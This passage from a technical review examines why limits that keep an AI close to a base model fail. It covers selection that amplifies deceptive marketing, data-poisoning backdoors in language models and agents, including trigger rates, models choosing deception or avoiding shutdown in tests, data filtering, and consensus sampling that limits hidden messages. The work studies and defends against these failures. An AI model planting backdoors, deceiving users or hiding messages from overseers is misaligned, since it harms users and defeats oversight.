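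*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ranking of models with a measure of similarity between situations. Its agent asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward and its rate of asking both approach zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. This convergence can be slow. The bound on the total shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With ten dimensions, the bound grows as T^0.95, almost as fast as T.

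### Tasks the demonstrator can't do

Any limit that keeps an agent close to human behavior also restricts what it can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible.

A LessWrong commenter on Cohen and colleagues' work objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another answered that if people can extend their judgments of reward to new situations, they can probably extend their sense of normal behavior too. The first commenter thought judgments of reward extend further, since a person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it.

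A third reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier, and suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a text as well as to its tokens. Summarizing can't increase a divergence (the data-processing inequality), so this would add something only if the limit for the summary were tighter than the limit for the text. The penalty would also still compare the summary with the same imitator's predictions of a normal conversation.

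Asking the demonstrator for help doesn't remove the limit on the agent's ability. An agent that is unsure how to cure malaria would be asking someone who doesn't know either.

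## When the base itself contains harmful behavior

A perfect imitator reproduces the faults of its source. If the people in the data sometimes lie, it will lie equally often. Its density ratio is 1 and its KL divergence is zero, so no limit on distance from the base can rule it out. A policy that lies more often may still be within the limit.

### When misconduct pays

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 sales pitches for a company, and 50 of them contain a false claim. The company ranks the pitches by expected sales and keeps the best 100. False claims sell well, so 30 of the 50 dishonest pitches make the cut, along with 70 of the 950 honest ones. The dishonest share has gone from 5% to 30%. In general,

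share after selection = share before × (chance that a harmful option makes the cut) / q,

which here is 0.05 × 0.6 / 0.1. Keeping the best tenth respects a ratio cap of 10, but that cap would have allowed a dishonest share of 50%. With q = 0.05, the cap would have allowed every pitch to be dishonest. A cap is useful against rare harms, and misconduct that people engage in every day isn't rare.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) measured this effect by training language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were told to stay truthful. Disinformation became about 2.9 times as common and deceptive marketing 1.14 times as common, so a ratio cap of 10 would have permitted both increases.

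### Poisoned data

Someone can also put harmful behavior into the base deliberately. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can post. An attacker who plants documents there may be able to create a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. This attack is called data poisoning.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a large model as in a small one. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model. In this joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained 72 models with 600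 million to 13 billion parameters, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in its data. Backdoored models wrote gibberish after a trigger, and all the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training data.

Writing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behavior, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

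Later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced a more dangerous behavior, a backdoor that made an agent run a harmful command on the user's machine. They trained three models on web text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran such a command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. With the other kind, the larger agent's rate was 10.5%.

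The poisoned text came to about 100 million tokens, over 200 times the amount in the 250 documents, so these high rates don't show what a few hundred documents could do. But the largest model still ran the command in some cases when only about 500,000 tokens, or 1 in 200,000, were poisoned.

Limits based on a poisoned model fail because the model makes the harmful behavior likely when the trigger appears. If a harmful action has a probability of one in a million normally and 0.9 after the trigger, the one-tenth rule then keeps that action and removes every alternative below 0.09. A ratio cap of 2 doesn't restrict the action, since twice 0.9 is more than 1. A KL penalty can discourage a repair, because lowering the probability from 0.9 to zero moves the policy ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, away from the poisoned reference.

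The average probability of harm can still be very low. If one input in a million contains the trigger, the average is about two in a million, but an attacker who controls the input can raise the probability to 0.9 by including the trigger.

### Who is the model imitating?

Adam Jermyn's worry about a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist applies even without an attacker, because a model trained on many authors has to infer what kind of author would have written the text it is continuing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that even prompting for a good person may produce someone who only thinks they are good.

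Selecting for quality can turn a negligible share of the base's answers into most of the output when honest authors rarely meet the standard. Suppose a model imitates an honest expert in 99.99% of its answers and a deceptive AI in the other 0.01%, and that the AI's answers always pass. If one expert answer in 100 also passes, about 1% of the passing answers come from the deceptive AI. If the standard rises so that only one expert answer in 10,000 passes, the AI's share is half, and at one in 100,000 it is 91%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how often real models imitate such an author.

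There is some evidence that what people write about AI affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most of the text about AI from the training data lowered this to 31%. On questions drawn from different sources, the rate fell from 40% to 22%.

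Random guessing would give 50%, so the 45% is not evidence of a strong preference for misconduct. The drop after filtering is more informative, though it was measured on hypothetical questions about what an AI would do.

### Costs that benefits used to balance

Even well-meaning people may be a poor base for a quantilizer. Taylor worried that ordinary actions might have large hidden harms, balanced only by equally large hidden benefits. A quantilizer could lose those benefits even when its guarantee holds exactly.

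Suppose half of a bank's loans leave the borrower better off by 10 and half leave the borrower worse off by 10, so the average effect on borrowers is zero. Taylor suggests defining an action's cost as how much worse it is than doing nothing, with a cost of zero for actions that help. By that measure, the average cost of the bank's loans is 5. If the harmful loans pay the most interest, a 0.5-quantilizer that ranks loans by interest makes only harmful ones. Its average cost is 10, twice the base's, which is the most the theorem allows. But the average effect on borrowers has gone from zero to a loss of 10 per loan.

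Counting a missed benefit as a cost doesn't solve the problem. Measured against the best loan, a good loan costs 0 and a bad one 20, so the base averages 10. The guarantee then limits the quantilizer's average cost to 20, which still allows it to make only bad loans.

The damage depends on how the score relates to the unforeseen effects. If interest were unrelated to borrowers' welfare, the quantilizer would make good and bad loans equally often and still break even. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice.

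### Safe in one setting

Behavior that is safe in its original setting may not be safe in another. One investor who sells shares in a panic hardly affects the market, but a million copies of an AI that imitates that investor could crash it.

The same model can also look safe or unsafe depending on what users ask for. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator separately on several datasets in which between 0% and 9.6% of the images were unsafe, such as violent or sexual ones. For ordinary prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever the training data. On a test in which nine prompts out of ten tried to elicit unsafe images, the rate rose from 16.6% with the cleanest data to 26.4% with the most contaminated. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have missed this difference.

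### Removing harmful training data

The most direct remedy is to filter the data before training, but filtering has limits. The model with the 16.6% rate was trained without any image that the filter's classifier flagged as unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues then removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, which made up 14.7% of the total, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. They suspect that the generator can combine harmless elements into unsafe pictures. Fine-tuning the model trained on the cleanest data on a small, entirely safe set of real photographs raised its rate by 8.7 percentage points.

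In these experiments, the *share* of unsafe images determined the result. The same 96,000 unsafe images produced a rate of 20.6% in a dataset of about 8 million and 26.2% in a dataset of 1 million. For backdoors, the *number* of poisoned documents mattered. The two cases probably differ because clean images counteract unsafe ones, whereas clean documents almost never contain the trigger and so can't teach the model a different response to it. Filtering out half of the harmful data should therefore help with unsafe images, but it may leave enough poisoned documents for the backdoor to work.

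Filtering has worked best against specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats, using a keyword list that flagged about 8% of the documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted relearning the knowledge during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it.

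More precise filters can work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model needed only about a 7,000th of the compute to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, compared with about a 30th when they removed whole documents. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This reduced accuracy on harmful questions by 33% relative to random guessing, while preserving useful abilities.

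These results may not extend to misconduct such as lying, which requires no specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers after safety training. They speculate that filtering works on precise facts because only a few documents contain them, while a tendency to behave badly can arise from many sources.

For tendencies, adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AIs that behave well in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the training data. The rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, while filtering lowered it only to 31%. Many of these documents described situations similar to the test questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions that had no matching documents. After both models received the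 same additional training, including safety training, and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was still 9% with the added documents and 34% without them. Adding the documents lowered average performance on standard benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities but lists obstacles, including expense, classification errors, the web's many languages, and the fact that harm often depends on context. Discarding data may also reduce a model's performance. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough compute, models trained on unfiltered web text predicted text better than models trained on any of five filtered versions. Their filters selected for quality, not safety, and the strictest kept only 2.1% of the data,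 so the result is weak evidence about a safety filter that removes 8%.

### Requiring several models to agree

The consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues, described in the previous section, can also protect against a backdoor when nobody knows which model has it. The table shows three models' probabilities for the answers to a prompt that contains a trigger. Only the first model is poisoned.

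| Answer | Poisoned model | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Safe answer 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| Safe answer 2 | 0.05 | 0.399 | 0.599 | 0.2245 |

Using the answer of a randomly chosen model would produce the harmful answer 30% of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 (the number of models assumed safe) accepts a drawn answer with probability equal to its value in the last column divided by its average over all three models. This probability is 0.001/0.301, or 0.3%, for the harmful answer and 0.225/0.35, or 64%, for safe answer 1. If the method stops after four rejections (R = 4), it returns the harmful answer about 0.2% of the time and gives no answer 9% of the time.

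The probability of harm is guaranteed to be at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, and the proof is short. In each round, the chance of returning a particular answer is the average of its s lowest probabilities (the last column of the table). This average can't exceed the answer's average probability under *any* s of the models, including the safest s. Summing over all harmful answers and all R rounds gives the limit, which is 4 × 0.001 = 0.4% here. Because the argument works for any set of answers, nobody has to define harm in advance.

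The same reasoning applies to hidden messages. A bad model can affect only which of up to R draws the method returns, or whether it returns one at all, so it can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response. With R = 3, that is 2 bits. The model can send a longer message over repeated requests.

To defeat the method, an attacker must plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the k models, or two of the three here. This may be easier if developers collect their data from the same websites, since one set of poisoned pages could then reach all the models. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about jailbreaks, some of which work on many models at once.

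The method also needs the safe models to *overlap*, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same answers. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. Models 2 and 3 overlap by 0.80. If they overlapped by only 0.2, Kalai and colleagues' bound on the chance of no answer after R rounds would be 0.9^R. It would take 22 rounds to get that bound below 10%, and the limit on harm would then rise to 22 times the safe models' average risk. With an overlap of one in a million, which is plausible for long texts, the method would need so many rounds that the limit on harm would be useless.

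### What testing the base can show

A developer who can't remove every harm from a base can try to measure how often harm occurs. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance that reviewers find nothing harmful in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. A developer whose reviewers find nothing harmful can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/n. Under a ratio cap of 100, the optimized policy's rate is then at most about 300/n.

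| Samples without harm | Limit for the base | Limit under a ratio cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |

Kalai and colleagues' image experiment shows how little a small test can rule out. Their method returned no hidden numbers in 30 attempts, but the 95% confidence interval still extends to 12%. (It is slightly wider than the 3/n rule suggests because it allows for error in both directions.)

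Testing supports much weaker conclusions if the policy has a KL budget instead of a ratio cap. With a cap of 10, 300 harmless samples are enough to limit harm to 10%. In the five-action example, the smallest KL budget that allows the 0.1-quantilizer is 1.75 nats. To guarantee the same 10% limit with that budget, the base's rate of harm would have to be about one in a billion, which would take about 3 billion harmless samples to establish.

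The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful sample. If they miss half, the limit for the base doubles to 6/n. They may miss nearly all samples containing some kinds of harm. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that no practical inspection can reliably find certain hidden messages or security flaws.

The samples also have to come from the situations in which people will use the system. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents ran the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples on ordinary prompts, and their benchmark scores looked normal. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a billion, a test of a million inputs has a 0.1% chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it in the first request.
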